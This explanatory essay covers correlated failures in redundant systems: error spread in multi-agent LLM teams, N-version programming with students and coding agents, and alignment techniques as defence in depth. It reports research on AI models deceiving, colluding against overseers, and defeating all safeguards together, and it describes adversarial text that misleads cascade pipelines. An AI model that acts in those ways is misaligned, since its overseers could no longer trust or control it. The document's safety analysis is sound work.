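*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined single handoffs in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct the message. The agent's answers still shifted towards the specific wrong answer in the message. A developer who adds a reviewer should therefore give it independent evidence and consider having it answer before it reads the other agents' answers.

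### Predicting the outcome from each agent's response

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each agent responds to errors, rather than one transmission rate for the whole team. Its method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), runs the same question twice, once unchanged and once with an error inserted. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output changed, for four kinds of error, including false facts and irrelevance.

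From these pairs, REPA estimates how each agent's input changes with the outputs of earlier agents, and how its output changes when its input changes. For a new question, REPA needs only the size of the initial error and the order in which the agents ran to calculate the rest.

With a single kind of error and a simple chain, the calculation is a product. If three agents pass on 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of the change in their input, the final change is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36 of the original. If an agent receives the error by several routes, REPA adds their contributions. For a whole team, let the matrix W contain the effect of each agent's output on the output of every agent that reads it. The total effect along all routes is:

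S = I + W + W² + … + W^L

W² covers routes with two links, W³ those with three, and L is the length of the longest route. If agents work in a loop for a fixed number of rounds, REPA counts each turn as a separate step, so the record of a run contains no loops. The spectral radius of W is then zero for every team, including those in which errors spread widely. For a run of limited length, the relevant measure is the size of this sum, which works for chains as well as meshes.

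Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six multi-agent frameworks. They compared its predictions with those of a direct regression, which estimates the final change from the initial one and ignores the steps in between. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most affected, is exactly right.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
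|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The average rank correlation was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression. REPA is much better at predicting which conditions let errors through, but hardly better at predicting how large the final change will be. In a further test on ten topics, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49.

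The comparison also favours REPA because REPA receives information about whether an error went to one agent or to all of them, while the direct regression pools errors from all starting points. Averaged over the six arrangements, an error in the input that all the agents share lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4. A regression with the same information might have closed some of the gap.

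Another weakness is that the model scoring the changes in the prediction experiment could see a description of the intended error, although it was instructed not to treat this as evidence. The description could have influenced both the measurements REPA learned from and those used to test it.

REPA's rankings are still useful for deciding where to intervene. In one experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled some of the agents, which reduced the team's accuracy from 32% to 17%. They then used each method to choose one agent and restored that agent's original instructions. REPA's diagnosis compared each agent's decline with the decline it had inherited from earlier agents, and restoring the agent it identified raised accuracy to 31%. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was less effective, since that agent may only be passing on another agent's failure.

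### Pipelines that start with a cheaper model

Engineers also use "cascade" for a money-saving design in which a small model answers first and a stopping rule, usually another small model, decides whether to accept the answer or send the question to a stronger model. "Cascade" in this sense refers to the way work is divided, not to a spreading failure, though such a failure can occur in these systems too.

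Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, tested whether such a pipeline has weaknesses that its strongest model lacks. They added text to the questions that was designed to mislead the small model and the stopping rule. In one pipeline, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Normal questions | Questions with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 48% | 16% |
| Strong model alone | 76% | 63% |
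| Whole pipeline | 78% | 21% |
| Decisions by the stopping rule | 86.5% | 18% |

Under attack, the pipeline was far more fragile than its strong model but still slightly more accurate than its small one. Many questions that the strong model could have answered never reached it.

For a pipeline with l stages, Sun and colleagues express the difference as a sum over the stages before the last:

P(pipeline wrong) − P(last model wrong) = Σ P(stop at i) × [P(model i wrong given stop at i) − P(last model wrong given stop at i)]

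The pipeline does worse than its last model if it tends to stop on questions the last model would have answered better. An attack can make such stops more frequent or more harmful.

The paper argues that even without an attack, a pipeline normally makes more errors than its strongest model. This follows only if the strong model is at least as accurate as the smaller models on every group of questions they keep. The pipeline in the table does not meet that condition, since it got 78% of normal questions right and the strong model got 76%. A small model can be right where a strong one is wrong, and a good stopping rule can exploit this. For most of the other pipelines tested, the strong model alone did slightly better than the pipeline.

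An attacker can also make a pipeline's stopping rule send easy questions to the expensive model, a risk that no single model has. In the researchers' tests, this raised the cost by up to 148.9%.

Testing the small model alone would reveal its drop to 16%, but a developer might accept that result, expecting the strong model to catch mistakes. With a perfect stopping rule, the pipeline would have answered at least 63% of the attacked questions correctly, because one model or the other would have correctly answered every question that the strong model could answer. The pipeline fell to 21% only because the small model gave wrong answers and the stopping rule accepted them.

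## Twenty-seven versions of one program that failed together

In that pipeline, an attacker misled the small model and the stopping rule together. Components can also fail together when nobody attacks them and none receives another's output. The best-studied case comes from ordinary software, where engineers sometimes have several teams each write the same program so that one team's mistake does not ruin the result.

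In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs every version on each input, and a voter accepts the answer that most versions give. A system of three versions fails only when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a million.

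Advocates expected the versions to fail independently because they thought teams working apart would make different mistakes. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that voting would let developers use less reliable versions and spend less on checking them. One suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

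Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, doubted that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes at the same difficult points.

### Writing and testing the versions

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, and the researchers counted a run as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

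The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with one another. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

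Given the 27 failure rates, independence predicts that two or more versions would fail together on 127 inputs, a figure that Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* supplies. The actual number was 1,255. The gap is even wider for larger groups of versions, as a calculation from the same failure rates shows:

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
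|---|---|---|
| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | Fewer than 1 | 704 |

Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs. The total number of inputs on which more than one version failed was about 100 standard deviations above the number expected if the versions failed independently. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

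Versions from different universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher or computer does not explain the result. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably have had none in common.

### Shared mistakes and shared failures

The researchers found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

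Counting shared mistakes would have been a poor way to predict shared failures. The mistake about cosines caused multiple versions to fail on the same input only eight times. The mistake about straight lines caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. Mistakes that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program, also made versions fail together.

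Voting still helped a great deal. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the data how every possible group of three versions would have performed. On average, a group failed on 37 inputs in a million, 19 times fewer than a single version. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about one input in a million, roughly 640 times fewer than a single version. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three versions but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

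### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), quote their objections and answer them:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The students followed no rigorous method | They followed the method of the critics' own earlier experiments |
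| The programs were of low quality | They failed on 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in one UCLA experiment, though its inputs may have been harder |
| 200 tests were too few | The students had already tested their programs, and the 200 tests only screened them for the experiment |
| The task was too small to allow different solutions | The programs averaged 554 lines and the critics' Pascal program had 1,288, and both are small by industrial standards |
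| Later UCLA work found few identical faults | That work counted faults and did not test whether failures were independent |

The last objection would have been the most damaging, but the reply to it is convincing. An experiment led by NASA, with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, did test independence and also rejected it. One of the critics, John Kelly, was in the group that did the analysis.

The reply is weaker on what should count as a failure. Mark Joseph, another critic, objected that the experiment counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. A voter that receives three different answers can at least raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson answer that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft that needs its controls to stay in the air, but not of the Swedish railway system, where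 the signals turn red and the trains stop safely when the two programs disagree.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, agrees that nobody can assume independence but suggests that the anti-missile task may have exaggerated the dependence. Many of its outputs are true if any one of several conditions is true. A program that gets one condition wrong still gives the right output when another condition is true, so the mistake shows only on inputs for which all the others are false. Those inputs are the same for every version, so mistakes can surface together even if the programmers made them independently. Bishop estimates that this effect could make joint failures 10 to 100 times more frequent than independence predicts.

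This effect could play little part in the NASA task, yet voting among three versions reduced failures only by a factor of four, mainly because several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter management of the teams, voting reduced failures by a factor of about 13. The critics were therefore right that better development can reduce shared faults, but they had no evidence that it makes failures independent.

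### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written independently can fail dependently. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. Now pick two versions at random. Since the teams worked separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

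P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a version. Its square is the predicted rate at which two versions fail together if their failures are independent, and Var(θ), the variance of difficulty, is the error in that prediction. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Making programs more reliable does not by itself make their failures independent, because the few inputs that still cause failures may do so in many versions.

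Suppose half of all versions fail on each of 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together at a rate of 0.005² = 0.000025. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher. If one version has failed, the input must be among that 1%, so the other version fails half the time.

Voting does not help in this example. On a hard input, one version fails with probability 0.5, and so do at least two of three versions, or a majority of any larger odd number. Adding versions would help if only 40% of versions failed on the hard inputs, and would make the system worse if 60% did.

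Eckhardt and Lee also work through a milder case in which no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail and the average failure rate is 0.0002. An engineer who assumed independence would calculate that five versions were enough to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but it actually takes 17.

The formula also applies to the 27 student programs. On average, a pair of versions failed together on 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate accounts for only 0.5 of those, and the variance of difficulty accounts for the other 12.5.

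### Methods that fail in different places

The variance appears in the formula because both versions come from the same pool of possible programs, so an input that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider versions that teams write by deliberately different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B, the joint failure rate becomes:

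P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose half of method A's versions fail on 1% of inputs, and half of method B's versions fail on a different 1%. A version from A and a version from B then never fail together, whereas the probability of joint failure would be 0.000025 if their failures were independent.

Bishop describes two programs from a project on nuclear reactor protection that had faults in similar functions. One fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two faults could not make both programs wrong on the same input. Other pairs of faults in the project caused failures on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they were independent. Using different programming languages had little effect on how many faults the versions shared.

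Keeping teams apart can also introduce mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the work separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements. Airbus used separately written software for the A320, A330 and A340, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on it.

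### The beta factor

Reliability engineers face a similar problem with hardware. Two pumps may be separate machines, but one flood or one bad maintenance procedure can stop both. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have such a common cause. In the simplest model, a common cause stops every redundant component, or channel, and all other failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

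P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.0011. Independence would give 0.0001.

Nearly all of the 0.0011 comes from the common cause, so adding a third channel would lower the chance that every channel fails only slightly, to about 0.001. Making each channel ten times more reliable, with β unchanged, would make joint failure about ten times rarer, not a hundred times. An engineer who needs a bigger improvement has to reduce β, for example by putting the pumps in separate buildings.

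The model is convenient because it needs only one extra number, but it assumes that every common cause makes all versions fail, which does not fit the student programs. Matching how often an average pair of them failed together requires a β of about 0.018. The model then predicts that all 27 versions fail together on about 12 inputs in a million, but no input made more than eight fail. It also predicts that a voting group of three fails on about 14 inputs in a million, well below the actual 37, because it leaves out inputs on which only some versions fail.

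Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* treats hardware much as Eckhardt and Lee treat software. Components fail more often in some operating conditions than in others, and this variation makes them fail together. As with software, deliberately different designs could in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Why testing cannot establish independence

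*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows why testing cannot establish beyond doubt that a set of programs is independent in systems such as flight controls, which may need a failure rate below one in a billion per hour.

In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three versions run once a second and each fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, the voting system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. Without that assumption, they put the chance anywhere between zero and about one in 100. The upper limit is actually half that, because the system fails only if at least two versions fail together, but almost all of the claimed safety still comes from assuming independence.

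Now suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be more than 300 times rarer. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the testers could easily conclude that the versions were independent.

Studying less reliable programs and extrapolating doesn't work either, because nobody knows how dependence changes as programs improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst student programs one at a time, the benefit of voting among three programs fell from a factor of 19 to 7 and later rose as high as 92. In the NASA data, voting helped least in the conditions where single versions were most reliable. So although several experiments had refuted independence by then, experiments cannot establish it for programs that almost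 never fail.

Lower reliability targets avoid the problem, because engineers can test the complete system without assuming anything about its parts. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. A target of one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. By the same calculation, a target of one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion demands.

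### The experiment repeated with coding agents

The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of paying several teams. Language models can now write many versions cheaply, so it is more important to know whether those versions fail together.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

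| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs defeating two or more versions, expected | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs defeating two or more versions, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of three versions with voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but they failed more often when grouped in threes. Voting cut the agents' failure rate by a factor of only three, compared with 19 for the students. Even the threefold reduction overstates the benefit for a typical group, because more than half of the single-version failures came from one program that the others could easily outvote.

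Voting helped so little because the remaining programs shared so many failures. Among the 21 versions that failed at least once, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the 21 had identical failures, even though different tools had written them in different languages.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, which came from an ambiguity about angles, but the mistake about circles was an error in geometry that a clearer specification might not have prevented.

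### Twelve models and 224 problems

One specification can't show how widespread the problem is. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 224 programming-contest problems. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed a basic check and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

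For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were scattered at random. On ordinary tests, the average excess was two standard deviations, and 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average excess was 3.4 standard deviations. They conclude that the programs' failures coincide more on hard inputs. But most of that rise would be expected because there were twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and the same correlation produces a larger excess, measured in standard deviations, when there are more tests.

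They also simulated voting, and compared the improvement over the average program with the improvement that independent failures would have allowed:

| Programs voting | Share of the possible gain, all combinations | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 43% | 27% | 44% |
| Five | 44% | 24% | 44% |

Five programs captured hardly any more of the possible gain than three. Using different models helped most, different languages helped a little, and different prompts made almost no difference. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 69% of the possible gain with five programs.

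The reported reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which counts a program as reliable only if it passes every test. By the paper's other figures, only about 68% of the programs that survived the basic check passed every test. The comparison between one model and several is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

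The prediction under independence assumes that all of a problem's tests are equally hard. The researchers list this as a limitation, because some of the measured correlation may come only from differences in difficulty. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, though, differences in difficulty are why versions fail together, and they still make a voter less reliable.

Programs that seemed to fail in different ways often shared a mistake. For one problem about the layout of a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of them had the same flaw of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were.

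No combination of models did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 by itself and 0.97 in the best mixed group. A developer who can tell which model is best should compare it with any voting system before paying for several models. The study did not include the largest models of its time, so the numbers may differ for newer models.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

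In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, stronger models had less correlated failures than weaker ones because they avoided simple errors that the others shared. Goel and colleagues, cited in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), found the opposite. They measured how often models agree on wrong answers, after allowing for chance, and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Both findings may be right, since they concern different tasks and models. Neither would justify assuming that the next generation's failures will be more correlated, or less.

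Similar errors also matter when one model checks another's work. Ghanem cites an analysis of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. A model that tends to write a certain flaw may also tend to overlook it in another model's code.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from another source. Suppose a checker misses 10% of flaws that people planted but 40% of those the writing model produced. The ratio is 4, and a developer who relied on the 10% figure would expect only a quarter of the flaws that actually get through. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and a ratio below 1 would be the favourable case that Littlewood and Miller described.

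The ratio is specific to each pair, so a checker that works well with one model may work badly with another. Choosing a different vendor doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because vendors train their models on much of the same public code. Tools that work differently, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, need not miss the same flaws as a model, at least for the kinds of flaw they cover. They can still miss an error in the specification, because they check the program against the specification rather than what the user needed.

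## Seven alignment techniques and the failures they share

Unlike N-version programming, defence in depth uses safeguards of different kinds, so that if one fails, another can still prevent the harm. Nuclear engineers have relied on it for decades. According to the Foom magazine article *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack*, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said in published safety documents that they will apply it to their most advanced AI systems.

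The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of defence for a power plant:

1. Cautious design and good construction prevent failures.
2. Control systems detect abnormal operation and correct it.
3. Emergency safety systems control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Accident management limits the accidents that go beyond those plans.
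5. Emergency services outside the plant reduce the harm from any radiation that escapes.

The advisory group considers it essential that the levels are independent, because a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Engineers therefore put duplicate safety systems in separate fire zones. Independent levels are not feasible against some events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor's pressure vessel. Engineers try to make these events rarer through their choice of materials, regular inspections and wider safety margins.

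### Holes that line up

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are mistakes and rule violations by people working directly with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor design, which may cause no trouble for years.

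The picture suggests that each slice has its own holes, which move at random. Nancy Leveson, who tested independence in the 1986 experiment with student programs, objects that the model assumes independent barriers. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) quotes this objection but defends the model as a picture that people with different expertise can share. It also quotes Reason's view that the model was never meant as a scientific model that an experiment could refute. This defence is fair, but an engineer still can't get a probability from the picture. People also interpret the picture differently. When Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, asked 85 people who knew the model well how to make health care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, although the model supports both.

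Reason's account does allow for shared causes, because one latent condition can open holes in several slices. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives an example with three checks against operating on the wrong side of the body. Staff label the X-ray, the surgeon marks the patient, and the team checks the mark and the records in the operating room. An emergency can weaken all three checks, because a hurried technician may mislabel the X-ray, nobody may mark an unconscious patient, and the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room.

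### Ten safeguards and one shared condition

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Dung and Mai examine whether alignment techniques, which are methods for ensuring that AI systems do not cause harm, fail independently enough for defence in depth to work. They begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten techniques fail or none does, the probability is 0.1. The ten together are then no safer than any one of them, and ten times as likely to fail as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

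Real safeguards probably fall between these extremes, as in the beta-factor model. If a condition that defeats every safeguard has probability c, and each safeguard otherwise fails with probability q, then:

P(all n fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

If c is 0.01, the joint failure rate is at least 0.01, however good the safeguards are the rest of the time. For ten safeguards, that is 100 million times the figure for independent failures. If each safeguard's overall failure rate stays at 0.1, β is 0.1 and the joint failure rates are:

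| Safeguards | Independent | 1% shared condition | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 | 0.1 |

With the shared condition, going from three safeguards to ten lowers the risk by only about 7%. The condition accounts for a tenth of each safeguard's failures, so an engineer who studied the safeguards one at a time could easily overlook it.

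### The techniques and their failure modes

Dung and Mai look for such conditions in seven techniques:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
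- **AI debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions, but would not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker models, developers train a stronger model on the results, and the process repeats.

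They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, and consider seven that could affect many techniques:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't accept the expense or loss of performance that the technique brings.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** early in training, models start pretending to share human goals.
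- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns from alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

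In the table, "Yes" means the failure mode applies to the technique, a dash means it does not, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider it unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
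| Debate | ? | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation take few resources to use, but any one of five conditions could make all three fail. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared training process. A model first learns most of its abilities from a large dataset, and developers then adjust its behaviour. All three techniques also need a supervisor that can judge the model's work. RLHF avoids collusion only because its feedback comes from people rather than a second AI system.

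Dangerous generalisation is the most widely shared failure mode, since it applies to every technique except Scientist AI. If a developer used the other six, it could be the shared condition in the calculation above.

### Which techniques overlap least

The seven techniques form 21 pairs. For some of these pairs, this table shows how many failure modes the two techniques share, first with unclear entries left out and then with each counted as a "Yes".

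| Pair | Shared failure modes | With unclear entries counted |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 6 | 6 |
| RLHF and RLAIF | 5 | 5 |
| RLHF and representation engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF and Scientist AI | 0 | 1 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 | 0 |

Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair that share no failures, however the unclear entries turn out. Representation engineering may fail if a model is deceptive or generalises dangerously. Scientist AI is meant to have no goals to hide, and it does not rely on alignment training. Its main weakness is that it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have a strong incentive not to build it. A developer who planned to use both might therefore end up with only representation engineering.

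Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects may be better placed to pay for Scientist AI. For companies, they highlight combining debate with representation engineering, which they expect to cost less. Here they overlook that, in their own table, both techniques have the generalisation failure mode.

This pair may also be weaker against deception than the table suggests. Debate has a dash for deception because each debater can expose the other's lies, but that works only if the debaters oppose each other. Two deceptive models with the same aim would have a reason to collude, and collusion defeats debate. Deception can also defeat representation engineering, so deceptive models that colluded could defeat both techniques.

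The techniques that share the fewest failures can also be hard to combine. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering fit the usual training process. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture and new training methods. However, a Scientist AI could act as a separate check on an ordinary agent, so developers might not have to merge the two designs.

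### What the yes-or-no entries hide

The table is based on the judgement of two researchers, who describe their analysis as exploratory. Their text and table are sometimes inconsistent. In the text, they suggest that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has a dash for both. Counting these would raise the number of failure modes for iterated amplification from two to four. They also conclude in the text that capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, which the table marks as unclear.

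A "Yes" in the table does not show how likely the condition is or how often it would make the technique fail. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of occurring and two techniques are exposed to it. If the condition always defeats both, the probability that it makes them fail together is 0.1. If it instead defeats each one independently 10% of the time it occurs, that probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The table would be the same in both cases, but the risk of joint failure differs by a factor of a hundred.

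The number of shared failure modes also depends on how the researchers divide up the list. Splitting "capability" into very high ability and sudden jumps would give some pairs an extra shared failure mode without changing any system. It would also separate some techniques that the current table groups together, such as RLHF and weak-to-strong generalisation. RLHF fails when people can no longer judge a model's answers, whereas the main concern for weak-to-strong generalisation is a jump that leaves the old model too weak to supervise the new one. If abilities rose steadily to a very high level, RLHF could fail while weak-to-strong generalisation still worked.

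Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety testing and governance, but note that these could be promising parts of defence in depth because they differ so much from the seven techniques.

Knight and Leveson could count joint failures by running each program a million times, but nobody can test alignment techniques against catastrophes that way. Researchers can measure joint failures for narrower safeguards, such as checks on an agent's proposed actions. In October 2026, Yang reported in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that pairs of AI judges missed the same dangerous actions far more often than the product of their individual miss rates predicts. When a rule-based check was paired with a judge, the joint miss rate was close to that product.

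### An adversary that looks for the overlap

A commenter on the Foom article objects that studying correlations between failure modes is pointless against an intelligent adversary, which could make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The adversary might be a person or the AI system itself. This is a good reason not to multiply average failure rates, because an adversary can search for the rare cases in which every safeguard fails. The table is still useful, because bringing about a separate condition to defeat each of two safeguards may be harder than bringing about one that defeats both.

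*The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), a blog post that argues for combining many techniques, acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system might break them all at once. It answers that the system would not know exactly which safeguards people had put in place. Secrecy could make a deliberate attack harder, but it would not help against dangerous generalisation, which can defeat a technique without the system planning to. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the system can learn about the safeguards from published research or by testing them.

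### Choosing the next safeguard

Even without probabilities, the table can help a developer decide which technique to add. Adding RLAIF to RLHF would give little protection against RLHF's five failure modes, because RLAIF has all of them. Representation engineering has only two of the five, so it might still work if people could no longer judge the model's answers. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that research often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even if those techniques fail more often. They also suggest keeping some alternatives in reserve in case conditions change.

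A weak technique can be the better addition. Take the ten safeguards with a 1% chance of a condition that defeats them all, and two candidates for an eleventh:

| Eleventh safeguard | Its own failure rate | Joint failure rate of all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Fails only under the shared condition, but always then | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fails half the time, whatever the condition | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The first candidate is fifty times more reliable by itself but barely changes the joint failure rate, while the second halves it. This comparison assumes that the second candidate's failures are unrelated to the condition, and a developer would need evidence for that. OpenAI similarly concluded from its July 2026 security incident that the controls protecting each security objective must be independent of one another.

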